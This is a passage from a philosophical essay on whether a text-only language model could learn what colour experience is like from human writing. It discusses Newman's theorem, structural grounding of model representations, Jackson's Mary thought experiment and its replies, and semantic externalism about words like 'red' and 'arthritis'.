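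Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, looked for such positions in people's judgments of how similar pairs of colours are. They searched for the pairing of colours across people that best preserved the similarities, without assuming that one person's red corresponds to another's, and then checked whether red was paired with red. According to an earlier abstract of the study, the similarities alone were enough to recover the correct pairing for people with typical colour vision. The method could not align the judgments of colour-blind people with those of people with typical vision. This is good evidence that human colour space is uneven enough to make many swaps detectable.

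Two people whose similarity judgments match may still have different experiences. Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that if I see red differently from you, I may also see every other colour differently, with all the relations among the colours unchanged. Language models can also produce similarity judgments that match people's, and Allen does not think this shows that the models see colour. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) likewise treat a match in similarities as necessary for two experiences to be the same, but not as direct evidence that they are.

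The unevenness rules out reshuffling the familiar hues, but not replacing them all. By Newman's theorem, four qualities that no human has felt could have distances of 3, 2, 4 and 5 between them, and so could the trumpet, the brick, the stamp and the teaspoon. A reader could learn from a complete table of distances that one hue is unusually close to another, but not that the table was about hues.

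### Structural theories of consciousness

Several current theories describe experience in mathematical terms, which makes them vulnerable to the same objection. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* examines claims of the form "the structure of conscious experience is E", where E might be a space of colours with distances between them. Researchers usually count such a claim as true if the points of E are qualities of experience and the relation specified by E exists. By Newman's theorem, the relation always exists if there are enough qualities, so we learn only how many qualities there are from the claim.

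With people, we can get round this by pointing. If I hold up a card and say "that is sepia" to someone who knows I am explaining a colour word, we both know which quality I mean. Kleiner argues that this fails for language models because they do not use language as we do. That reason is open to dispute, but pointing also fails for a text-only model for the simpler reason that it cannot see the card.

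Kleiner's remedy is to require that something in the experience correspond to the mathematical relation. For two shades of red to count as similar, there must be an experienced similarity between them that persists when a change of experience preserves the relation and disappears when a change breaks it. Newman's theorem cannot guarantee that such an experience exists, so the claim that the shades are similar is no longer empty.

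Kleiner acknowledges that the test has difficulty with very uneven structures. If the only change that preserves a structure is to leave everything where it is, adding relations does not affect which changes preserve it, so the test cannot distinguish the richer structure from the poorer one. The unevenness that prevents people from swapping hues unnoticed may therefore also make it harder to say which structure their experience has. The remedy starts from experienced similarities, which a reader who has never had the experience would lack.

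Neurophenomenal structuralism is a programme that tries to match the structure of experience with structures in the brain. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) argues that the brain's later processing must also be able to use the matching neural structure, so that this structure shapes the behaviour from which researchers infer the structure of experience. Philosophers have made much the same demand of language models.

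### Does a text-only model have only structure?

The physicist Jochen Szangolies has argued that a text-only model has nothing but structure. Training gives the model a pattern of relations among tokens. By Newman's theorem, any collection of things with enough members has that pattern under some relation, so the pattern alone cannot make the token "red" stand for a colour or anything else in particular.

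A more exact version of the argument uses a device named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Write a theory as one long sentence T that contains some terms for things we can observe, O₁ to Oₙ, and other terms for things we cannot. Then replace each of the unobservable terms with a variable and say only that something fills its place:

∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ T(X₁, …, Xₘ, O₁, …, Oₙ)

Demopoulos and Friedman explain that if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observations is true, its Ramsey sentence must also be true, provided the world contains the right number of things. A text-only model "observes" only text. If we credited it with any theory of lemons and stoves, that theory's Ramsey sentence would be true under the same conditions as long as its predictions about text were true. The model would then know about text and, at most, how many things the world contains.

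The argument may prove too much, however. Demopoulos and Friedman note that Hilary Putnam later used a very similar argument to raise a puzzle about how *anyone's* words refer to things. If ordinary speakers do refer to lemons, as most people think, something other than structure must connect their words to the world. It could be acquaintance, a causal link, or the way people use their words. Whether the argument works against language models depends on which of these it is and whether models have it.

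### The reply that the relations are specific

Newman's theorem is about the existence of some relation or other, whereas researchers who study language models choose a particular relation before they look at the data. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the internal states of 14 language models with brain scans of people who were reading or listening to stories. In both the models and the scans, they measured which words had states close to one another. They then used some of the words to learn a mapping from the brain scans to a model's states, and tested it on other words.

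With the best models, the correct word was among the ten nearest candidates about a quarter of the time. Guessing would have done this less than 1% of the time on the larger set of words. Larger models generally matched the brain scans better. Li and colleagues conclude that Newman's objection does not apply to their result, because they fixed both relations in advance and the match could have failed.

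They are right that the result is not trivial. But it was the researchers who knew which numbers came from brains and which from a model, and who supplied the word pairs used to learn the mapping. Researchers can learn something about a model from such a match without the model gaining any information about the world. The scans also recorded responses to words, so even a perfect match would not show whether the model's states represent the things the words refer to.

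Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models' internal states can be grounded in the world, but they do not base their argument on structure alone. In a passage that Li and colleagues quote, they warn that structural matches are "trivial to find". Li and colleagues answer that a match can ground content if the system uses the distances between the model's states.

### The reply that the model uses the structure

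Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains what a structural match must do to count as representation, starting with rats. Place cells in a rat's brain are each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so the pattern of links between cells matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. On several models of rats' route planning, the brain uses these links to find the shortest way to a goal. If the links matched the layout less well, the rat would get lost more often. This is a reason to say that the cells represent places and that the match is more than a coincidence.

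Williams draws two conditions from such cases. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Slight colour differences between someone's neurons might happen to match some pattern in the world, but the neurons would not represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to their colour. Second, success at the system's tasks must depend on the match. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

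There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. At certain layers, a model added a particular vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was about to answer "China", its answer tended to shift towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is more complicated than addition.

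The second condition is harder for a text-only model to meet, since all its tasks may seem to concern only text. Williams calls this the text-boundedness challenge. Researchers have found that a model's states for colour words partly match human colour space, but the model may be using only the statistics of those words, which happen to match that space too.

Williams thinks the answer depends on what the model was trained to do. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody noticed. "Warsaw" would still be the most likely next word in most texts, but it would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital. A model trained only to predict text would succeed by saying "Warsaw". Many models are also trained on people's ratings of their answers, which are based partly on truth. For these models "Warsaw" would be a failure, so their tasks concern Poland itself. A model trained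 only on prediction might still keep track of the real capitals to help it predict what people write, including the mistakes of someone who is bad at geography.

An experiment could help decide which structure a model uses. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could shift a model's internal states towards the real pattern of capitals or towards the pattern of words that occur together, and see which change improved its answers more. Chen and colleagues have done part of this for the locations of cities. When they pushed a model's states away from a city's true position, the model became worse at naming the city's country. But as Williams notes, they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing the word statistics. So text-only models may represent the real world in this way, and for some subjects this is perhaps likely,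 but nobody has shown it conclusively.

If such experiments succeed, they will answer the objection about reference. The model's states will stand for Poland, not for a set of teaspoons with the same structure, because the model's success depends on being right about Poland. By the same reasoning, its states for "red" could stand for the colour of tomatoes.

The model's success would not show that it knows how red looks. If everybody who wrote the training texts and rated the answers had experienced a quite different set of qualities, with the same similarities among them, they would have written the same sentences and preferred the same answers, and training would have produced the same model. The model would succeed equally well whatever people's colour experiences were like, as long as the pattern among them stayed the same.

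### The reply that one relation is known directly

A defender of the second-hand argument could instead follow Russell's letter and look for one relation that the model knows directly. Kleiner describes Holger Lyre's version of this move for the brain. Lyre holds that our sense organs carry certain relations of space and time from the world into the brain, so the brain has those relations themselves and not merely something with the same pattern.

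The obvious candidate in a text-only model is the order of tokens, but this is the order in which someone wrote the words, which often differs from the order of the events they describe. In "the thunder came after the lightning", the word "thunder" comes before "lightning". A model may learn how "after" works from many such sentences, but it is then relying on the pattern of words again.

Russell's other assumption, that different effects have different causes, seems more promising. People write "scarlet" in some contexts and "azure" in others, so the causes presumably differ too. A model whose states reflected this difference could be said to know scarlet as whatever makes people write "scarlet". That would be knowledge by description, tied to tokens as a reader's knowledge of Bismarck is tied to marks on a page. But a colour is linked less closely to its word than to the eye, because people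 often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false. Williams regards this as a significant obstacle to any account that relies on causal links between words and things.

Even if the tie held, it would establish what the words refer to but not convey how the experience feels. Russell used his assumption to infer the structure of unperceived causes, and he said their intrinsic character would remain unknown. For a person, these causes are physical events outside the mind, but for a text-only model they include the writer's experience of scarlet.

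### If quality is structure

All these replies assume that the look of red is something more than structure. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness denies this. Hendren and colleagues, who include Tononi, hold that "all quality is structure". They mean the experience's own structure, which consists of its parts and how they fit together, not its similarities to other experiences. On this view, someone who knew the full structure of an experience of red would not be missing any further ingredient.

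This may be the most hopeful view for the second-hand argument, since text is best at passing on structure. But the theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in the system that has it, and a model can contain a description of such a structure without being built that way, just as a computer can store a plan of a bridge. People have probably not written that description down, either. Hendren and colleagues think we can partly describe the inner structure of seeing a space or hearing time pass, because we can pick out some of its parts, but they count the redness of red among the experiences that introspection cannot break down. Writers can report that scarlet is closer to orange than to blue, but if they cannot find the parts of redness in their own experience, they cannot describe them to anyone else.

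## The scientist who has never seen colour: what Mary lacks

In 1982, Frank Jackson used a thought experiment to test whether a complete science of colour could convey the redness of red, even if writers cannot describe it. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she learns everything physical that happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". Then she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and most people seem to agree. In a 2022 survey cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red.

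Philosophers have given five main answers to what Mary lacks: a fact, some abilities, acquaintance with colour, a concept, or nothing. Each answer has different consequences for the second-hand argument.

### What Mary learns and what Jackson concluded

Jackson aimed the story at physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), he set out the argument roughly as follows:

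1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. She does not know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them on her release.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* separates the intuition that physical knowledge does not tell Mary what seeing red is like from the conclusion that physicalism is false. A critic of the second-hand argument needs only the intuition. If Mary has to see red to learn what it is like, her books left something out, whether or not it is physical. Many physicalists accept that she learns something and disagree with Jackson only about what it is.

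Jackson argued that, before her release, Mary lacked knowledge about other people's experiences of red, which had a feature "conspicuous to them but until now hidden from her". He did not mean facts about her own experience of red, which she could not have known because she had never had one. Her case is therefore a good test of the second-hand argument, which also concerns how much a reader can learn about the experiences of others.

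A character in an older thought experiment is even more like a language model than Mary is. In 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who feels no compassion or piety but can predict everything that people do at a ceremony for the war dead, including every word they say. Feigl thought that even with perfect predictions, the Martian would lack acquaintance with what people feel, as well as the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings.

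When Mary leaves the room, she sees colours for the first time and also learns which colours other people see when they look at familiar things. Martine Nida-Rümelin separated these two changes with the case of Marianna, who goes from a black-and-white room into one with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas or pictures of the sky. Marianna now knows several colours by sight, but until she goes outdoors she can't say which of them other people see when they look at a clear sky. She could have found out sooner from labels naming the colours of the furniture. Text conveys this kind of information well, since people constantly write down what colour things are, but no label could have shown her the colours while she was still in the black-and-white room.

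### A new fact

In the 1980s, Jackson answered that Mary learns a fact. David Chalmers, who thinks the argument against physicalism is basically sound, agrees. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the argument proves too much. Suppose a lecturer who rejects physicalism appears on Mary's black-and-white television and tells her all about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. She would still seem to learn something on her release. So if the story refutes physicalism, it should refute the lecturer's view too.

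Jackson replied that the lecturer could tell Mary some things about qualia, but not everything. For instance, she could learn that the quality people call "yellow" differs from the one they call "blue" nearly as much as white differs from black. Mary could learn all of physics from black-and-white television, but Jackson saw no reason to suppose that she could learn everything about qualia that way.

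A language model's training text is more like this lecturer's talks than Mary's science books. It contains a vast number of people's reports of what they have seen and felt, but no complete neuroscience. On Jackson's early view, such reports can convey how experiences resemble and differ from one another, which is their structure, but they leave out a fact about each quality. If so, the first premise of the second-hand argument fails, because people cannot put everything they know about their experience into words.

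Mary can at least learn from text that there is something to know about seeing colour. C. D. Broad allowed for this in 1925, when he imagined an archangel who knew the exact structure of ammonia. The archangel could not know that ammonia had a smell, Broad wrote, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Being told would teach him that ammonia has a smell, but it might not teach him what it smells like.

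### New abilities

David Lewis agreed that lessons can't teach anyone what Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, tastes like. But Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, denied that the lessons leave out any information, by which he meant anything that rules out an open possibility. In his view, someone who has the full physical account and then tastes Vegemite rules out nothing new. They instead gain abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it, and predicting whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Laurence Nemirow had earlier proposed a similar account based on the ability to imagine. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, listed the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that most readers miss Lewis's special use of "information" and so take him to be ruling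 out every kind of knowledge of truths.

Lewis explained the idea with an imaginary machine that has two parts. One is a "smart data bank", which stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it meets and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. There is no reason to expect the machine to make a template from a description alone. Lewis says that if it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability but not information, although he adds that it lacks information "in usable form". A text-only model has learned to recognise many patterns of tokens, but for colours and tastes it is much like the data bank.

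On this account, a complete library would contain every truth about colour and lack only abilities. If "the content of experience" means only truths, the second-hand argument still holds. If the phrase also covers abilities, the first premise fails, because someone can describe a taste without putting into words the ability to recognise it.

Words can sometimes produce these abilities, however. Earl Conee describes Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is very good at visualising shades that lie between ones she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, and she can now imagine it. Conee argues that she does not know what cherry red is like until she imagines it, so the ability is not sufficient for the knowledge. But the example also shows that one sentence can give a person an ability that Lewis thought lessons could not impart. The sentence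 worked because Martha had already seen burgundy and fire red.

A more serious objection is that people can have the knowledge without the abilities. We can tell apart many more shades side by side than we can remember. Someone who looks closely at one square on a paint chart seems to know what that exact shade is like. A minute later they cannot pick it out from its neighbours or imagine it rather than the shade next to it. If knowing what the shade is like were just a matter of having these abilities, they would not have known it even while they were looking. *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"* (Cath 2024) quotes Barbara Montero making a related point about labour pains. She remembers that they hurt, but "I can't remember what they felt like". Conee imagines an extreme case, a Mary who cannot visualise anything. He says that while she stares at her first tomato, she plainly knows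 what it is like to see red.

Nemirow replied that we credit people staring at tomatoes with this knowledge because we assume they can also imagine the colour. If Mary cannot imagine colours, as Conee supposes, she may lack the knowledge too. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, finds this reply unconvincing because it shows only that the knowledge and the ability normally occur together.

A defender of Lewis could do better by allowing knowledge of what an experience is like to be approximate. Lee argues in *Knowing What It's Like* that such knowledge ranges from exact to approximate, partly because people's powers of recognition and imagination are limited. Someone who has looked away from the paint chart can still imagine a red close to the one they saw, so they have approximate knowledge of it. This fits what people retain afterwards, but it does not explain the exact knowledge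 they seem to have while looking. Cath notes that one could combine the two accounts, using acquaintance to explain the knowledge people have during an experience and Lewis's abilities to explain how they retain it.

The paint chart also raises a problem for text. If a person loses exact knowledge of a shade on looking away, a writer who describes the shade the next day no longer has that knowledge to put into words. A sighted reader of the description will therefore lack exact knowledge of the shade, as will a text-only model.

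### Acquaintance with a quality she already knew about

Conee's own view is that Mary gains acquaintance with a property of experience, not a fact or an ability. If the redness of an experience is a physical property, Mary can know everything about it in her room, including when other people's experiences have it. She becomes acquainted with it on her release, because having an experience is the most direct way to be aware of its quality. Pitt, in *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts*, goes further and holds that the experience itself is the knowledge, with no thought required. A person who eats sea urchin knows how it tastes, even if they have no idea what they are eating.

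If Conee is right, a complete library would contain every truth about red and lack only red itself, as people experience it. The second-hand argument then fails at its first premise if it is meant to show that text passes on acquaintance, because people can write about what they are acquainted with but cannot put the acquaintance into the text. Conee gives no reason to reject the argument if it is meant to cover only truths.

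Mary does seem to learn a truth, however. She might say that she had often wondered how red looks and has now found out. Cath points out that wondering means having a question in mind, and that the answer to a question is a truth. Conee thinks Mary could already have known the answer in her room. She could have watched someone else look at a tomato and thought, "Seeing red is like *that*." But this seems a very different state of knowledge from the one she is in when she attends to her own experience and thinks, "Seeing red is like *this*."

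*Mary and Propositional Knowledge* defends a view like Conee's, partly on the ground that the English word "know" covers two things. Portuguese speakers use "saber" for knowing a truth and "conhecer" for knowing a person, a place or a thing. Mary may have gained only the second kind. A variant of the story supports this reading. Mary has become afraid of colours, so she makes lenses that keep her vision monochrome and display the name of each colour as text. Outdoors, she can point to anything and correctly say "this is red" or "this is turquoise". After many years, she stands before a red wall and takes the lenses off. She seems to have already had every answer about colour that anyone could give her, so whatever she gains is presumably not another answer.

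The lenses give Mary a correct, up-to-date report on every object in front of her, which no library could do, and she still gains something at the red wall. But the case does not settle whether she gains a truth. Anyone who thinks the right answer is "it is like *this*" will say that the lenses never gave her that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes that the account risks becoming trivial. If "acquaintance" just means having the experience, everyone already agrees that Mary gains it.

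### An old fact and a new concept

Jackson had another reason to think that Mary learns a fact. Suppose that in her room she once heard a lecture on whether we can know other minds. When she sees her first tomato, she decides she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same while she wavers, so her doubt must be about something else.

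Most physicalists would say that she is wavering about a fact she already knew and is now thinking of in a new way. This need not be mysterious. Suppose John is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam, but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say he already knew the fact itself.

On this view, Mary gains a phenomenal concept, which a person can have only after having the experience. Philosophers disagree about how such a concept works. Brian Loar took it to be a capacity to recognise an experience when it occurs. On his account, the concept refers to a physical property because that property triggers the recognition. David Papineau once compared the concept to quotation, with the thinker using a sample of the experience to refer to experiences of that kind.

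Chalmers, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, makes clear what is new by separating concepts that the word "red" can express when people use it of experiences. One, which he writes red_C, is the concept of *the quality that red things typically cause in normal people in my community*. Mary can have this concept in her room. Another, R, picks out the same quality directly, by what it is like. When she sees the tomato and finds out that it is a typical red thing, she can learn that

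red_C = R

This is news to her, even though both sides stand for the same quality, just as someone who has met a man can learn that he is the first Chancellor of the German Empire.

A reader with no colour experience could get at most red_C from text, and red_C is a description in Russell's sense. Sighted authors have R in mind when they write about red. Even if their sentences are true and leave out no fact, the reader does not come to think of red as they do. The third premise of the second-hand argument therefore fails for concepts, though not for facts. William Lycan's version also casts doubt on the first premise. He holds that a person who attends to an experience uses a kind of inner word for it that has no synonym in English. If he is right, authors have never put that concept into words.

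Critics doubt that a new concept can rescue physicalism. People who have two concepts of one thing usually pick it out by two of its properties. For example, they identify Venus as the morning star because it appears at dawn and as the evening star because it appears at dusk. If Mary now picks out redness by a new property, that property may turn out not to be physical. Loar answered that a phenomenal concept refers directly, without any further property. His critics reply that if the quality merely triggers the concept, that doesn't explain how fully the quality is present to someone who thinks about it.

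Chalmers objects to the comparison with cases like John's. Someone who watched John from outside and knew all the physical facts would have nothing left to find out about where he was. Mary is in the same position with regard to everyone who sees colour, but she still doesn't know what their experience is like.

These objections concern physicalism, so they do little to help a defender of the second-hand argument. Denying that phenomenal concepts exist would help more. Pitt denies that they exist because he thinks a colour is the wrong kind of thing to be part of a thought. But he still counts the experience as knowledge, so in his view Mary lacks something even without the concept. Derek Ball and Michael Tye also deny that phenomenal concepts exist, arguing that Mary already has the ordinary concept of red experience because she shares a language with people who see.

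### Nothing, if she really knew everything

Daniel Dennett rejects the intuition that Mary would learn something when she first sees colour. In his version, first published in 1991, someone tries to fool her on her release by showing her a blue banana. She spots the trick because she knows in complete detail how blue and yellow things affect people. With a brain scanner, for instance, she could notice that her brain was responding as other people's brains respond to blue. Dennett thinks the intuition seems obvious only because we fail to imagine what knowing everything physical would involve.

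However, Mary looks at the banana before she works anything out. If she looks and then concludes "so this is blue", she has formed a belief that she apparently could not have formed in her room. Dennett needs the stronger claim that she could have worked out how blue would look while still in the room. In his defence, none of us has Mary's knowledge, so our sense of what she could work out may be a poor guide. This caution is reasonable, but it gives no positive reason to think she would succeed.

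Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s. He still thought that his argument had to be answered, but in *Postscript on Qualia* he held that one could in principle deduce "the redness of our reds" from enough physical information. He argued that seeing red leaves a trace in memory, which sustains our knowledge of what seeing red is like. The causes of that trace, and of the whole change in Mary, are purely physical. Since we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires, he concluded that we should not think Mary learns anything beyond the physical.

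Jackson also tried to explain why he had been so sure that Mary learns something new when she first sees colour. We usually have to work to collect information about how things are related. For example, a visitor to Chicago has to bring together many separate facts to find out whether the weather is typical for the time of year. Jackson now thought that seeing red gives us this kind of complex information at a glance, which makes it seem like information about an inner quality. His explanation assumes that experiences are only representations of how things are, which a critic of physicalism will not accept.

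Both Dennett and the later Jackson imply that a complete library would leave out no information. Mary's books contain finished physics, chemistry and neuroscience, but nobody has written those books, so the second-hand argument still fails at its first premise when applied to existing text. Even with such books, a text-only model might be at a disadvantage compared with Mary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a being with no suitable visual system might be unable to imagine colours from physical knowledge, even if Mary could.

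A defender of the argument might welcome another of Jackson's concessions. He now said it had always been a mistake to think that someone must have seen red to know what it is like, because a false memory trace would be enough. So something other than seeing might produce the right state, but Jackson gave no reason to think that reading could.

### Mary has eyes and a text-only model has none

In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me*, Harnad argues that Mary is far ahead of ChatGPT because she has used her eyes all her life. She sees black, white and grey, so the words she uses to explain colour vision are grounded in her senses. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, could touch things and feel herself move. People can build new ideas from grounded words. For example, nobody could ever observe Harnad's "peekaboo unicorn", but a reader can understand what it is from the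 words "horse", "horn", "vanish", "eyes" and "observing instruments". ChatGPT has no grounded words to start from, so Harnad concludes that it is "talking, but ABOUT nothing".

Newman's theorem helps to show why Mary differs from a text-only model. Because Mary has seen many greys, she knows what it is for two things to look alike. When she reads that orange looks more like red than like blue, she knows which relation is meant. A text-only model may learn all the same comparisons without knowing that they are about how things look.

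Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, distinguishes three grades of knowledge of what an experience is like. People have gold-standard knowledge if they have had the experience themselves, and silver-standard knowledge if they draw on similar experiences of their own. With bronze, they know truths about how the experience feels but have nothing of their own to compare it with. An ambulance officer who has never been to war may reach silver by reading veterans' accounts, because she has faced injured and violent people herself. Mary could reach only a poor silver for red, since greys are not much like red. If a text-only model has no experiences, it can reach at most bronze for any colour, taste or pain. It also would not be able to do what Martha did with cherry red, because it has not seen the reds on either side.

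The story of Mary does not establish Harnad's conclusion that the model's words are about nothing. Her word "red" is about red even before she has seen any, and what she says about tomatoes while still in her room is true. Harnad would attribute this to the other words that she has grounded. He may be right, but Mary always has such words, so we cannot infer from her case what happens to a speaker who has none. Williams's work on language models suggests that words can also be about things through a system's success at tasks that depend on how the world is.

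The comparison also changes two things at once, since Mary has both senses and feelings. Harnad counts both as necessary for meaning and puts feeling first. He grants that if there were nothing it felt like to see or understand something, meaning would consist only of the practical skills of sensing and handling things.

The lenses that display colour names can detect the difference between red and turquoise, but presumably they feel nothing. If the word "red" on their display is about the wall's colour even when nobody reads it, then words can be about things without any feeling behind them, and a text-only model needs only sensors. If the word is about the wall's colour only because Mary reads it, then a camera would not help the model, and Harnad's objection would apply to any machine without feelings, whatever sensors it had.

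## Words used on other people's authority: "arthritis", "elm" and "red"

Mary's word "red" can be about red before she has seen any, perhaps simply because she learned the word from people who see. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that many words work this way. Ordinary speakers use them to talk about things they could neither pick out nor describe. If "red" and "pain" are such words, a learner might be able to think about red and pain without ever seeing or feeling anything.

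### Elms, beeches and a pain in the thigh

Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew little about either except that it was a tree, yet his words "elm" and "beech" referred to different kinds of tree. If he had pointed at an elm and said "this is a beech", he would have said something false, which is possible only if his word "beech" referred to beeches. His beliefs could not explain the difference, because he believed the same things about both trees. Putnam explained it by saying that ordinary speakers defer to experts, letting them settle what a word applies to.

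This is a form of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as how other people use it.

In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts. A patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is a disease of the joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. Someone might object that the patient never had the concept of arthritis, but had a private concept, "tharthritis", for a disease that can affect both joints and thighs, and was wrong only about the English word.

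In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, Ball (2009) gives Burge's reasons for rejecting this. Before the doctor corrected the patient, they agreed that he had arthritis in his ankles. If he had been thinking of tharthritis, they would not really have agreed. It is also hard to see how he could then have shared any belief about the disease with a doctor who speaks only Chinese. And a man with a private concept should protest that he was right all along and that the doctor is quibbling about words, but the patient doesn't protest.

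Ball therefore distinguishes a concept, the part of a thought that stands for a thing, from a conception, a person's beliefs about that thing. The patient shares the doctor's concept of arthritis but has a poor conception of it. A deferential concept is one people can have despite such partial understanding, because their community's use of the word determines what the word refers to.

Names seem to need even less understanding. In Saul Kripke's picture, somebody gives a person a name, and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones in a chain that leads back to that person. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, who reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about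 Peano, although the only substantial description he has fits Gödel. If the name were short for that description, as Russell's theory suggests, Luke would have said something true about Gödel.

So people can do a lot with a deferential concept. Putnam can correctly believe that elms are trees. The patient can disagree with his doctor, learn from her that arthritis affects only joints, and tell a neighbour. Russell required thinkers to be acquainted with the parts of their own thoughts, so a reader could not rely on the writers' acquaintance instead. Externalists allow this reliance, at least for some words.

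### Mary defers

Ball argues that people can also use words for experiences on other people's authority. On this view, a person can have any concept of an experience without having had the experience, so there are no phenomenal concepts.

In her room, Mary can say that ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red, and that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. She learned the word "red" from people who have seen red, and she would accept their corrections. It is natural to say that she shares their beliefs, and so has their concept. Ball's opponents have to reply that her word expresses a substitute concept, and that she acquires the real one when she leaves.

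Ball finds this as implausible as tharthritis. After her release Mary can say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." This makes sense if she has answered the question she used to ask. By contrast, suppose someone who knows Venus only as Hesperus, the evening star, wonders whether Hesperus is bright, and later learns that it is also Phosphorus, the morning star. They can't properly say that they used to wonder whether *Phosphorus* was bright, because they didn't have that concept then.

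If Mary has only a stand-in for the real concept, sighted people would need both to share any beliefs with her, but nobody who thinks about red notices two sets of thoughts. Mary would also gain many new beliefs when she left the room, including the belief that what it is like to see red is not a number, yet that would hardly surprise her.

Ned Block has suggested that if people's colour experiences differed without anyone noticing, a public word like "red" could not express the concept each person has of their own experience. Ball answers that anyone with such a concept could coin a word for it, and others could then pick up the word and defer to its inventor. He adds that "pain" already seems to work like "arthritis", since many people believe that nausea is a kind of pain and would often give up this belief if corrected. Michael Tye reached Ball's conclusion by nearly the same argument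 in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009).

Their argument depends on how closely Mary resembles the patient. *Anti-individualism and phenomenal content* defends a middle position, on which people can defer to others about their own experiences, but only if they have some relevant experience themselves. Suppose Alice calls an area of a painting red, and Bob, who is better at sorting colours, tells her that it is orange. Alice may then doubt how she classified her own experience and defer to Bob about that too. But she has seen red and remembers it fairly well. Burge's patient was likewise right about most things to do with arthritis. If he had denied that it was a disease, we might doubt that he was thinking about arthritis at all. Mary has never seen red, so on this account her word "red" expresses little more than *the quality that other people call "red"*.

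This limit on deference is reasonable, but it is odd to use it to exclude Mary. She knows far more facts about red than the patient knows about arthritis, and she makes fewer mistakes. To exclude her, we have to assume that introspective contact with red matters more than knowledge about it, which Ball would dispute.

### Having a concept and mastering it

Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, grants for the sake of argument that Mary has the concept of red while still in her room, but denies that she has mastered it. He compares Joe, who has heard of atoms and molecules but cannot explain them, with Josie, an expert chemist. Both may know that water is H₂O. Alter says Joe has knowledge_P, where P stands for possessing the concepts, and Josie has knowledge_M, where M stands for mastering them. In these terms, testimony can give Mary knowledge_P of truths about colour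 experience, but she gets knowledge_M of them only when she sees colours.

Alter wants to defend Jackson's argument against physicalism, but physicalists can use the same distinction. Someone who has merely heard of prime numbers cannot deduce that there are infinitely many, even though a proof exists. Perhaps truths about experience also follow from physical truths, and Mary fails to deduce them only because she lacks mastery. Alter notes that Gabriel Rabin made a related reply in 2011.

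Tye objects that gaining mastery is not a discovery. He can know that a certain tree is an elm even though he defers to experts about what counts as an elm. If he later becomes the world's leading authority on elms, he does not then discover that the tree is an elm. Alter answers with a case from Thomas Nagel. A philosopher who lived before Socrates hears from a reliable source that matter is energy, and much later learns the physics behind it. Alter thinks we could call this gain in understanding a discovery.

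Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, replies that the philosopher discovers many truths of physics, but not that matter is energy. It would be bizarre for him to say "I never knew that matter is energy, but now I know", whereas Mary can quite naturally say "I never knew what it is like to see red, but now I know". Ball seems right that the two cases differ, but the difference does not help anyone who thinks that deference gives Mary everything. On Ball's own view, she already has the concept, and her remark still needs explaining.

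Mastery would be a better explanation if we could define it without simply requiring the experience. Alter gives examples instead of a definition, and says that Mary's mastery after her release is comparable to that of ordinary sighted people. The botanist's mastery of "elm" consists largely of knowing truths about elms. By that measure, Mary had mastered "red" years before her release, and better than nearly everyone who can see.

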